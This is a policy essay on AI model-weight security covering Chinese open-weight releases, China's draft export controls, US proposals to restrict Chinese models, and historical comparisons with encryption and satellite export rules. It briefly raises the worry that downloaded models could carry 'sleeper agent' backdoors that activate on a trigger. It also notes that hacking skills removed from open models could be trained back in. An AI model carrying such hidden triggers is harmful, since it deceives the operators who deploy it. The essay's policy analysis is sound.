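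Outside developers also improve a published model for free. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says this is particularly useful to a company trying to catch or displace a market leader. But competitors can use the same improvements, so a company that had taken the lead would have less reason to publish. Some Chinese developers may therefore stop publishing their best models if they catch up with American ones.

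The Chinese government benefits when other countries build on Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was Japan's largest model when it launched in March. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

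### What Xi Jinping said

On 17 July 2026 President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire expects the organisation to help spread Chinese open models abroad, but says it could also ration them.

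Xi also called for control in his speech. Webster notes that openness was the first of Xi's four main points and "security and controllability" the second. Xi ended by urging better protection against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, so Webster doesn't read it as a promise to allow every future release. He thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it presumably considered their risks acceptable.

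Webster finds it unlikely that Beijing will change its mind about open models once they help dissidents, though some observers expect this. China's identity checks and online surveillance would make the dissidents easy to trace, and running a top model at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests could more plausibly change Beijing's mind. That worry has grown since he wrote in August. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

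### Closed flagships and weaker hackers

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Earlier Qwen flagships had been open. The full model is available only through Alibaba's own services, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The company said it would soon release smaller models in the series (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

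Downloaders have lost little from this so far. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the 67.2 of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. Qwen4-Max did better on another coding test, DeepSWE, where it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5. If one company closes its models, the capability gap changes little as long as a competitor publishes something about as good.

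Moonshot has found a way to publish its model and still charge its biggest users. Its licence lets people use, change and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that offers the model to others as a service and has annual sales above $20 million must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a licence may make open release more affordable, but it won't stop criminals, who can download the model and ignore the terms.

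Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. It reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems in a test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model. Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data on finding and fixing flaws.

If this becomes normal, open models could fall further behind in hacking while keeping up in everything else. Stolen closed models would then be worth more to criminals, even though developers were publishing as much as before. But Moonshot's cut was modest, and someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material makes misuse harder but that no current method eliminates the risk.

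### China's draft export rules

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop non-state groups and other malicious users from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate and disguise malicious code for such attacks. It would also require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

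- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked which models would qualify. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had reached two trillion parameters. More will soon, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion. The ranking condition is vaguer. It covers performance, safety, usage and other measures, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

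The draft treats covered models differently depending on how they reach foreign users. The table combines the accounts in The Straits Times and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
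| As a new open release | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |

The US export rule of January 2025 would have let developers publish weights without seeking permission. China's draft also exempts technology that is already public, but it seems to require a licence before the first release. If licences were granted automatically, the requirement would be a formality unless officials later decided to scrutinise applications. It would also give officials advance notice of releases.

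One part of the announcement took effect immediately and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final rules arrive. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this includes licensing weights for use abroad, and warns companies not to rely yet on the easier treatment promised for open source. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases.

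The draft hasn't stopped publication. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply if it chose. But the autumn's releases may not show what companies will do in 2027, because ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to publish before the rules become final. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

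### American and European publishers

Developers elsewhere would keep publishing even if China's stopped. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives Poolside and Reflection in the United States and Mistral in France as examples. Such companies earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them, or selling AI agents that do tasks within a business. Investors have put far less into them than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings argues that Linux and Android show how companies can build profitable products on open systems, though it calls the analogy imperfect.

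Some larger American companies profit from open models indirectly. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers, so both gain when more people download models. OpenAI and Amazon have also published weights, but OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so it could stop publishing weights without losing much.

American open models are further behind, and some, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, depend partly on Chinese releases for training data. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American open developers would lose a source of training data and a competitor.

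### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government has considered making Chinese open models harder to use. On 22 July, as the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this on an industrial scale. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Bessent and the science adviser Michael Kratsios favoured a tougher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available.

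GZERO Media says listing the Chinese developers would effectively cut off unlicensed American access. The effect on someone who downloads a public file is less clear, because the list mainly controls what Americans supply to listed companies. A listed developer could lose American suppliers and customers, which might slow its next model.

The China FIREWALL Act, a bill in Congress, is narrower. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October, and the House sent it to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

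On 24 July, before the bill appeared, more than 20 technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published a letter asking the administration not to restrict open models prematurely. The letter argued that open models prevent dependence on a few suppliers and let more people find and fix security flaws. Nvidia, which organised it, had an obvious commercial interest, but OpenAI and Google later signed even though cheap open models compete with their own products.

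Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers who publish a model can no longer withdraw access, add safeguards or prevent misuse. This is a strong reason for a developer to think carefully before publishing, but a weaker reason for a government to ban a model that is already public, because the ban can't restore the control the developer gave up.

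### What a national ban could and couldn't do

A ban can change what law-abiding organisations use. Agencies can remove a model from their devices, and companies can check their suppliers' software. This would help if the model itself is dangerous. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, fears that Chinese models could contain "sleeper agents", hidden flaws that stay harmless until something triggers them. Keeping such a model out of a power station's software reduces that risk, even if criminals still use their copies. But checking product labels isn't enough to enforce a ban, as Rakuten's use of DeepSeek shows.

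A ban can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Criminals can keep their copies, share them privately or get new ones from a site abroad. They would still have a free substitute for a stolen model, just as good as before, so the ban wouldn't make weight security any more useful against them.

Some ordinary users might also evade a ban. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives pushes people towards tools that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey covered public AI services in general, so it is only indirect evidence about downloaded models. Defenders who obeyed a ban would lose tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

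Brookings adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It prefers that American companies compete by building better open models. Representative Ro Khanna also opposes a ban, but wants a federal agency to test every model for safety, wherever it comes from.

### If publication stops

Suppose Chinese developers published nothing after Kimi K3.1 Pro, and American open models stayed 177 days behind closed ones, as Amazon's Ergo was on Raschka's measure. The gap between open and closed models was 93 days on 3 December. It would grow by a day each day for another 84 days, until an American open model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and then stay at about 177 days, or roughly six months instead of three.

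In the earlier cost example, that would turn the security mandate's net loss into a net gain. If American and European developers stopped publishing too, the gap would keep growing, and so would the calculated gain. The formula probably overstates the benefit when the gap is very long, because defenders would eventually fix many of the flaws that a stolen model could exploit. Criminals would also keep every model they had already downloaded.

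The calculation is different for the Chinese state because a government that can stop a company from publishing a model can presumably also obtain the model for its own use. Beijing might get a better version than the public does, such as the unrestricted variant of Kimi K3.1 Pro, if Moonshot kept it.

| Attacker | Best substitute for a stolen American model now | Best substitute if Chinese developers stop publishing | Value of an American mandate |
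|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorist groups | The latest Chinese open model | An older Chinese model or an American open one | Rises |
| The Chinese state | Chinese developers' best models, including unpublished ones | The same | Hardly changes |
| States without a leading developer | The latest Chinese open model | The same as for criminals, plus anything China shares privately | Rises, but less for China's partners |

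If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, the case for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, would therefore strengthen more than the case for the much costlier defences against China's agencies. The change could also have smaller effects on the Chinese state. Chinese developers would learn less from one another's models, which might leave them further behind, but they might also earn more from closed models and spend the money on research.

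Closing Chinese models would also create new targets for theft. Criminals who could no longer download a leading Chinese model might steal one from its developer, and an American or European mandate wouldn't require that developer to improve its security. If Chinese companies guarded their weights poorly, criminals could still get models nearly as good as before, and much of the mandate's added value would disappear.

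## Would security rules drive AI development abroad?

A weight-security mandate that makes AI development slower or more expensive in one country gives companies and customers a reason to go elsewhere. Four different things can happen as a result, and not all of them make weights easier to steal, though opponents tend to describe them all as driving AI abroad.

| What happens | Example | Effect on weight security |
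|---|---|---|
| A company moves its legal seat | A developer re-registers in a country without a mandate | None if it keeps guarding the same machines, but harmful if it drops protections it no longer owes |
| A company puts new training or staff elsewhere | The next data centre or research office opens abroad | Harmful if the new site is less secure |
| Foreign rivals gain market share | A bank buys access to a foreign closed model | Lost revenue at first, but harmful later if the rival builds a leading model and guards it badly |
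| Customers switch to downloadable models | A software firm runs Kimi K3 instead of paying for Claude | Lost revenue, and no new secret weights for anyone to steal |

Training new models abroad is the most worrying outcome, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. When customers switch to a downloadable model, criminals gain nothing new, since they could already download it. But the closed developer loses money it could have spent on research or security, and can no longer monitor what those customers do.

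### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has restricted exports of commercially important technology before, and people made similar predictions then. In the 1990s, it controlled exports of encryption software as if the software were a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could generally export commercial products only with keys of up to 40 bits.

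In January 1996 a student used one $83,000 computer to find a 40-bit encryption key in eight days. Trying every possible 40-bit key would have taken it 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length in the US government's standard. Foreign buyers therefore had good reason to want stronger encryption than American companies could easily sell them.

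The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made over half the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general products such as word processors. But major powers wrote their own encryption, which the controls couldn't affect. Most Americans didn't use encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength, so the controls were only part of the reason it was rare abroad.

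*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. An industry campaign group paid for part of the study. The count also doesn't show how many people bought the products, or whether they would have existed anyway as the internet grew.

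The German company Brokat is better evidence that the controls helped a foreign rival. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market and an American branch with 20 staff. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of much more than encryption. Hoffman and colleagues took this example from a government advisory panel.

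American companies also found legal ways around the controls. A company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption. RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999 and hired two Australian cryptographers to run its technical work. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999) explains that the subsidiary could sell keys of any length if it used no American technology and no American employees worked on the product. The rule thus directly caused RSA to put new development abroad, with the government's agreement. *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, by WilmerHale, the law firm that advised the company, says the Commerce Department worked with them on the arrangement.

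Nobody could say how much business the export controls cost. One survey found $160 million of known losses in 1993, while an industry group estimated that $30 billion to $60 billion of computer system sales could be at risk in 2000. The National Research Council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because lost sales were hard to define. A foreign customer that never asked an American company for a bid might have been avoiding export paperwork, or might have thought the price too high.

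The Council also found that unpredictable licensing was itself a problem. Officials decided case by case, sometimes for classified reasons, and companies couldn't appeal. Some companies removed features that the rules would have allowed. A weight-security mandate that requires "adequate" protection without defining it could have a similar effect, since a cautious developer may base a project abroad rather than risk violating it.

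The government relaxed the controls in stages from 1996. By January 2000 companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. Foreign competition was one source of pressure, but a federal appeals court had also ruled against the controls in May 1999. The Berkman Klein Center describes a 2016 survey in which 546 of 865 encryption products came from outside the United States, though very few of the products counted in 1999 were still among them. Foreign companies kept launching new products long after the controls eased, so the controls can't have been their only reason.

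### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in the mid-1990s, and American companies helped to investigate the causes. Congress feared that their help had improved China's missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, from 1999.

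American satellite manufacturers then lost market share, according to figures from Via Satellite (2000), the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), The Space Review and a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

| Who reported it | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | 75% of contracts, 1995–99 | 38%, January to July 2000 |
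| Los Angeles Times, citing a trade group | 75% | 45%, late 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% |
| Air Force study | 63%, 1996–98 | 41%, 2002–05 |

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) disputes that the rules caused the fall. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, when satellites were still under ITAR. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s had also bankrupted several American satellite companies. Hoffner also points out that official statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually three years or more after the order. Much of the income in the supposedly ITAR-free years of 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered under ITAR.

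That objection doesn't apply to Via Satellite's figures, which count contracts when companies sign them. They show that the share halved almost immediately. But few companies order large satellites in any seven-month period, so a handful of decisions could have produced much of the drop.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that European manufacturers avoided American parts so that they could sell their products as "ITAR-free". The French company Alcatel Space began marketing such satellites in 2002, mainly to customers who wanted to launch from China. The first one flew in April 2005, so these satellites can't explain most of the decline that the Air Force study found. By 2013 Alcatel's successor had dropped the line, and American investigators found that its best-selling "ITAR-free" model had contained American parts.

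American export rules still mattered to some satellite buyers. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite covered by the rules since they changed.

Estimates of the money lost also vary widely. Companies in the Air Force study reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, or about $0.6 billion a year. That was about 1% of American space revenue. An industry association estimated the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense.

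In a later Commerce Department survey, space companies reported the effects of export rules. Their answers distinguish between kinds of displacement better than market share does. About 23% said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to avoid American parts, while 1.9%, or 23 respondents, said the rules had caused anyone to move production or research out of the United States. The survey would have missed companies that had left altogether, but the difference is large. Foreign customers and suppliers seem to have reacted far more than American manufacturers did.

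In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules, but it kept the ban on sales to China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites. The reform therefore did little to win back the customers the rules had most clearly driven away.

### When a rule raises costs but doesn't block sales

A weight-security mandate would probably have less effect than the limits on encryption and satellites did. Banks were largely exempt from the encryption limits, but a foreign-owned manufacturer couldn't easily buy strong American encryption at any price, and a Chinese operator couldn't easily buy an American satellite. A developer under a security mandate could still sell access to its models anywhere, though it would have higher costs and slower research.

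Environmental rules are a closer comparison, because they make production more expensive without stopping anyone from selling the product. Economists have studied for decades whether these rules drive factories away. In a 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that strict rules can affect trade, jobs and plant location in the short term, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the effects were small compared with general trends in production.

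The effects can be larger within one country, where moving is easy. Greenstone (2002) compared American counties under strict air-pollution rules with those under lighter ones. Over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs went to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller. By the same logic, a California mandate should displace more AI development than a federal one.

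Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) offered a reason for the small average effect. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move, because their plants are expensive and have to be near customers or materials. Whether a security mandate would drive AI development abroad therefore depends on how easily a leading developer could move, as well as how much the mandate costs.

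### Threats to leave California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to protect their most expensive models against theft and misuse. OpenAI warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, even one that moved its headquarters to another state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

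California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and no leading developer appears to have left the state because of it. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a law requiring a minimum level of security, because SB 53 doesn't set one. The largest developers also already published safety frameworks much like the ones SB 53 requires, so they could stay without changing much.

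Manus, which makes an AI agent, shows that an AI company can relocate quickly. It began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Several other Chinese-founded companies have also relocated, and better access to American investors, customers and technology is a more obvious motive than any security rule.

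Even after Manus moved, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. Manus was also unusually mobile because it had built its product on other companies' models and had no huge training cluster to leave behind.

### What ties a leading developer down

The National Research Council thought export controls might be more likely to stimulate foreign rivals in encryption than in traditional manufacturing, because software takes less capital to develop. The encryption company RSA, for example, could start work in Australia with two well-known specialists. Adapting a downloaded AI model also takes little capital, and a few people with rented servers can do it almost anywhere. But a company that does this has no secret frontier weights to protect, so a security mandate aimed at leading models needn't cover it.

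Training a leading model is much harder to move. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had about 15%, which leaves around a tenth for everywhere else. He also cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the graphics processors that AI needs. An American developer that wanted to avoid a domestic mandate could hardly go to China, so it would have to compete for the limited capacity elsewhere or build its own site.

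A new site needs chips, which the United States controls, and a great deal of electricity. It also needs investors willing to wait for it and specialists willing to live near it. A developer could move its legal seat more easily, since that takes mainly legal work, but the machines, the weights and most of the staff would stay where they were.

These ties are weaker for new data centres than for existing ones. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which offers plentiful energy and state money. No American weight-security mandate was behind that decision. Developers are already building data centres abroad for other reasons, and a mandate that applied only on American soil would give them one more.

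A foreign site needs its own copy of the weights to answer customers' requests, so it matters for security even if the developer does all its training at home. The abandoned US export rule of January 2025 tried to limit this form of displacement. According to Gibson Dunn, an American company with the rule's broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could have put no more than 25% outside the US and its 18 listed partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

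The United Arab Emirates wasn't on the partner list, so a company with 100 data centres of equal size could have put at most seven of them there. That limit would have slowed the move of computing power to the Gulf, but it wouldn't have protected the weights in those seven. The rule dealt with that separately, through security conditions for each site.

### Why Chinese models gained users

Chinese models have gained users very fast, which might look like displacement already under way. Rogin and Frankel report that by summer 2026 these models handled close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That share had nearly tripled since January.

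Downloads had already shifted toward Chinese open models by late 2025, when researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that these models had received about 17% of downloads over a year, just ahead of American ones at about 16%. A download may be for a student's experiment or for a company serving millions of people, so download counts measure interest better than use.

OpenRouter has its own bias. Its customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Tokens also aren't money. If a Chinese token cost a tenth as much as an American one, a 60% share of tokens would be only about 13% of spending:

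60 × 1 / (60 × 1 + 40 × 10) ≈ 0.13

Weight-security rules can't explain the increase, because the United States had no general duty to secure model weights in 2026. Price is a much better explanation. Rogin and Frankel say developers chose Chinese models for large batches of routine work, agents that call a model repeatedly, and specialised jobs because the models were cheap, capable and easy to customise. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude models cost about 2.5 to 45 times as much per task as Chinese open models.

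A mandate would change these prices very little. Suppose it cost the leading developers $0.9 billion a year, as in the earlier example, and they had combined sales of $60 billion. If they passed on the whole cost, prices would rise by 1.5%. Few customers who had already turned down a model at less than half the price would switch because of that increase.

Delay could matter more. If tighter security made each new closed model a month late while open developers kept their pace, the capability gap would shrink by a month, and more customers would find a free model good enough. The mandate would also be less useful because it would protect a smaller lead. Both effects would be smaller if open developers also slowed down because they had fewer new closed models to learn from.

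Another kind of government action may have helped Chinese models a little. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, even for American customers. People running downloaded models did not face that risk. But the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and the Chinese share had already been growing since January.

### Rules that still apply after a move

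How much AI development a security mandate drives abroad depends partly on whom it covers. If companies can escape it by moving something they can easily move, such as their registration, some will. Legislators can instead tie the mandate to something developers can't easily give up.

| The duty covers | How to escape it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Companies based in the country | Move the legal seat | The same weights may stay on the same machines without protection |
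| Weights trained or stored in the country | Use data centres abroad | The weights may go to less secure places |
| Models sold in the country | Stop selling there | It may miss models that a company uses only in-house |
| Models trained on chips the country controls | Train on other chips | It is hard to enforce abroad |

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models sold in the EU, so a developer gains nothing by moving its head office from Paris to Zurich. To avoid the rules, it would have to give up its European customers, which makes sense only if complying costs more than it earns from them. If security costs $300 million a year, a developer might leave a market that brings in $200 million of profit, but not one that brings in $2 billion. Small countries therefore have less power to impose such rules than the EU or the United States.

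A weight security rule in one market is also more likely than most product rules to change what companies do in others. A car maker can sell a cleaner engine in one country and a dirtier one in another, but a developer that sells the same model everywhere can't usefully guard only its European copies, because a thief would take one from somewhere else. Once a large market requires protection for every copy, the developer has already paid most of the cost, so it gains little by leaving smaller markets that have similar rules.

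A duty tied to chips could apply even more widely. The January 2025 export rule applied to closed models above its size threshold if they were trained on controlled chips anywhere in the world. Gibson Dunn thought few closed models would escape it, because almost all advanced chips depend on American technology. But the firm doubted that the government could enforce the rule abroad, or that foreign developers would know it applied to them.

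Foreign developers would also have a reason to avoid American chips, as European satellite makers avoided American parts. For now they would struggle to, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The satellite makers struggled too, yet investigators took years to notice that American suppliers were selling parts for "ITAR-free" satellites without the required licences. A regulator would find it even harder to establish which chips trained a secret model in another country.

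## Do security costs shield the largest developers from competition?

A developer with tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales could cover the cost of securing its weights with a small price rise. A small developer has far fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Critics of weight-security mandates therefore argue that these rules would benefit the largest developers by keeping smaller ones out.

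### Why size lowers the burden

A developer needs guarded storage, an insider-threat programme and a team of testers who try to break in, however many customers it has. These are fixed costs, so they take up a smaller share of a developer's revenue as it grows.

Suppose each developer spends $300 million a year, an equal third of the $0.9 billion in the earlier cost example. The last column shows a milder case, in which each spends a fixed $100 million plus 0.3% of revenue. The costs in both cases are invented.

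| Yearly revenue | Share spent if all $300 million is fixed | Share spent if $100 million is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 3% | 1.3% |
| $2 billion | 15% | 5.3% |
| $500 million | 60% | 20% |

A company that spent 60% of its revenue on security would have little left for research. Even in the milder case, the smallest developer spends a share of its revenue on security that is over 40 times the largest developer's.

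Some security costs rise with a company's size. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that containing a break-in can mean losing computing time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million, while stopping 2,000 costs $96,000.

Other measures are easier for a small company. Some experts RAND (2024) consulted wanted to limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens. A start-up with 30 researchers might already meet that limit, but a company with thousands of staff would have to exclude almost all of them.

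### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 might cost

Nobody appears to have published a reliable cost estimate for any of the three security levels. RAND says cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and in later work it estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to twelve months.

The closest thing to a cost estimate for SL3 comes from the Pentagon. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for defence contractors that handle sensitive information. In its October 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that the extra Level 3 requirements would cost a small contractor $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain. For a larger contractor, it estimated $21.1 million to set up and $4.1 million a year to maintain.

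An AI developer would probably pay more, because CMMC mainly protects information on company networks and SL3 includes many measures that CMMC doesn't. The engineering cost also seems not to be entirely fixed, since the larger contractor is estimated to pay about eight times as much as the small one.

There seems to be no public dollar figure for the cost of SL4. RAND's experts also disagreed about which measures are burdensome. Some said that limiting how fast data can leave systems holding the weights is very useful and barely affects legitimate work, while others said it doesn't work and severely harms legitimate use.

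Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, and a large AI data centre can cost that much without any special security, so the extra cost of SL5 could be a small part of his figure or most of it.

The time needed to reach SL5 is also uncertain. In May 2025 Thiergart said her task force wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the current path SL5 probably won't arrive until AI has automated much of AI research.

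Thiergart also warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret American programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She left open whether a developer could keep serving customers at SL5. RAND has since concluded that purpose-built sites can run finished models at that level, but that finding doesn't settle how much the rules would slow research.

Slower research could cost more than the security itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. If stricter rules slowed research enough to waste a tenth of that, the company would lose $500 million a year. This loss grows with the research budget, so it gives large developers no advantage.

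Estimates of attackers' budgets are easier to find, but they are a poor guide to the cost of defence, because a defender has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* puts the attacker's budget at up to $1 million for an operation that SL3 should stop and up to $10 million for one that SL4 should stop.

The assumed $300 million therefore lies between a few million dollars and tens of billions. If security cost $30 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 6% of its revenue on it, and the objection about competition would be much weaker.

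### How a company can profit from a rule it has to pay for

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant company can gain from something that makes its whole industry's costs rise, including its own. If competitors' costs rise more, they sell less or charge more, and the dominant company can then raise its own prices. It gains if, at its original level of sales,

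rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost

The developer with $65 billion in revenue would gain overall if the mandate let it raise prices by more than 0.5% without losing sales.

But a fixed cost doesn't push competitors' prices up directly, because they pay it however much they sell. The leader benefits only if some of them close or never start. Suppose the mandate closes a developer with $500 million in sales, and all its customers move to the leader. If the leader makes a 60% profit on those sales, it earns $300 million, just enough to cover its own security bill. If some customers go elsewhere, the leader loses money on the mandate.

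Driving out today's small developers would therefore hardly be worth the cost, but preventing one of them from growing into a competitor with tens of billions in sales could be worth far more.

The theory predicts that companies will lobby for rules they already meet and their competitors don't. Leading developers are probably near SL3, so the theory predicts that they will favour a mandate at SL3 and resist one at SL4, which would be expensive for them as well as their competitors.

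### What large developers have supported

The largest developers have had a few chances to back or oppose rules that touch on weight security.

| Rule | What it asks about weights | Support | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Protect the most expensive models against theft | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Publish a security plan and follow it | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead |
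| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Meet a security goal the developer sets | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |

SB 1047 came closest to a real mandate, and three of the biggest companies opposed it. Their opposition is hard to explain if they saw security rules as a barrier against small competitors, although the bill also had other provisions they disliked. The pattern fits the simpler explanation that companies accept rules that cost them little and resist those that cost more.

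Anthropic's record fits the theory better, because it supported rules close to what it already did. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. But a company that sincerely believed weight theft was dangerous would also protect its own weights and ask for a law, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support for these bills. Amodei's call for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before leading developers use new models internally is more informative. The wait would delay Anthropic and exempt small developers, though it would also slow Anthropic's closest competitors.

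In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most capable models and exempt smaller companies. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Companies' promises about their own security are also a weak basis for a mandate. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities. But AI Lab Watch, a critic of the developers, says the framework treats these levels as recommendations and gives no details to make them credible. If companies haven't paid for the security they describe, even a rule that copied their own documents would raise their costs.

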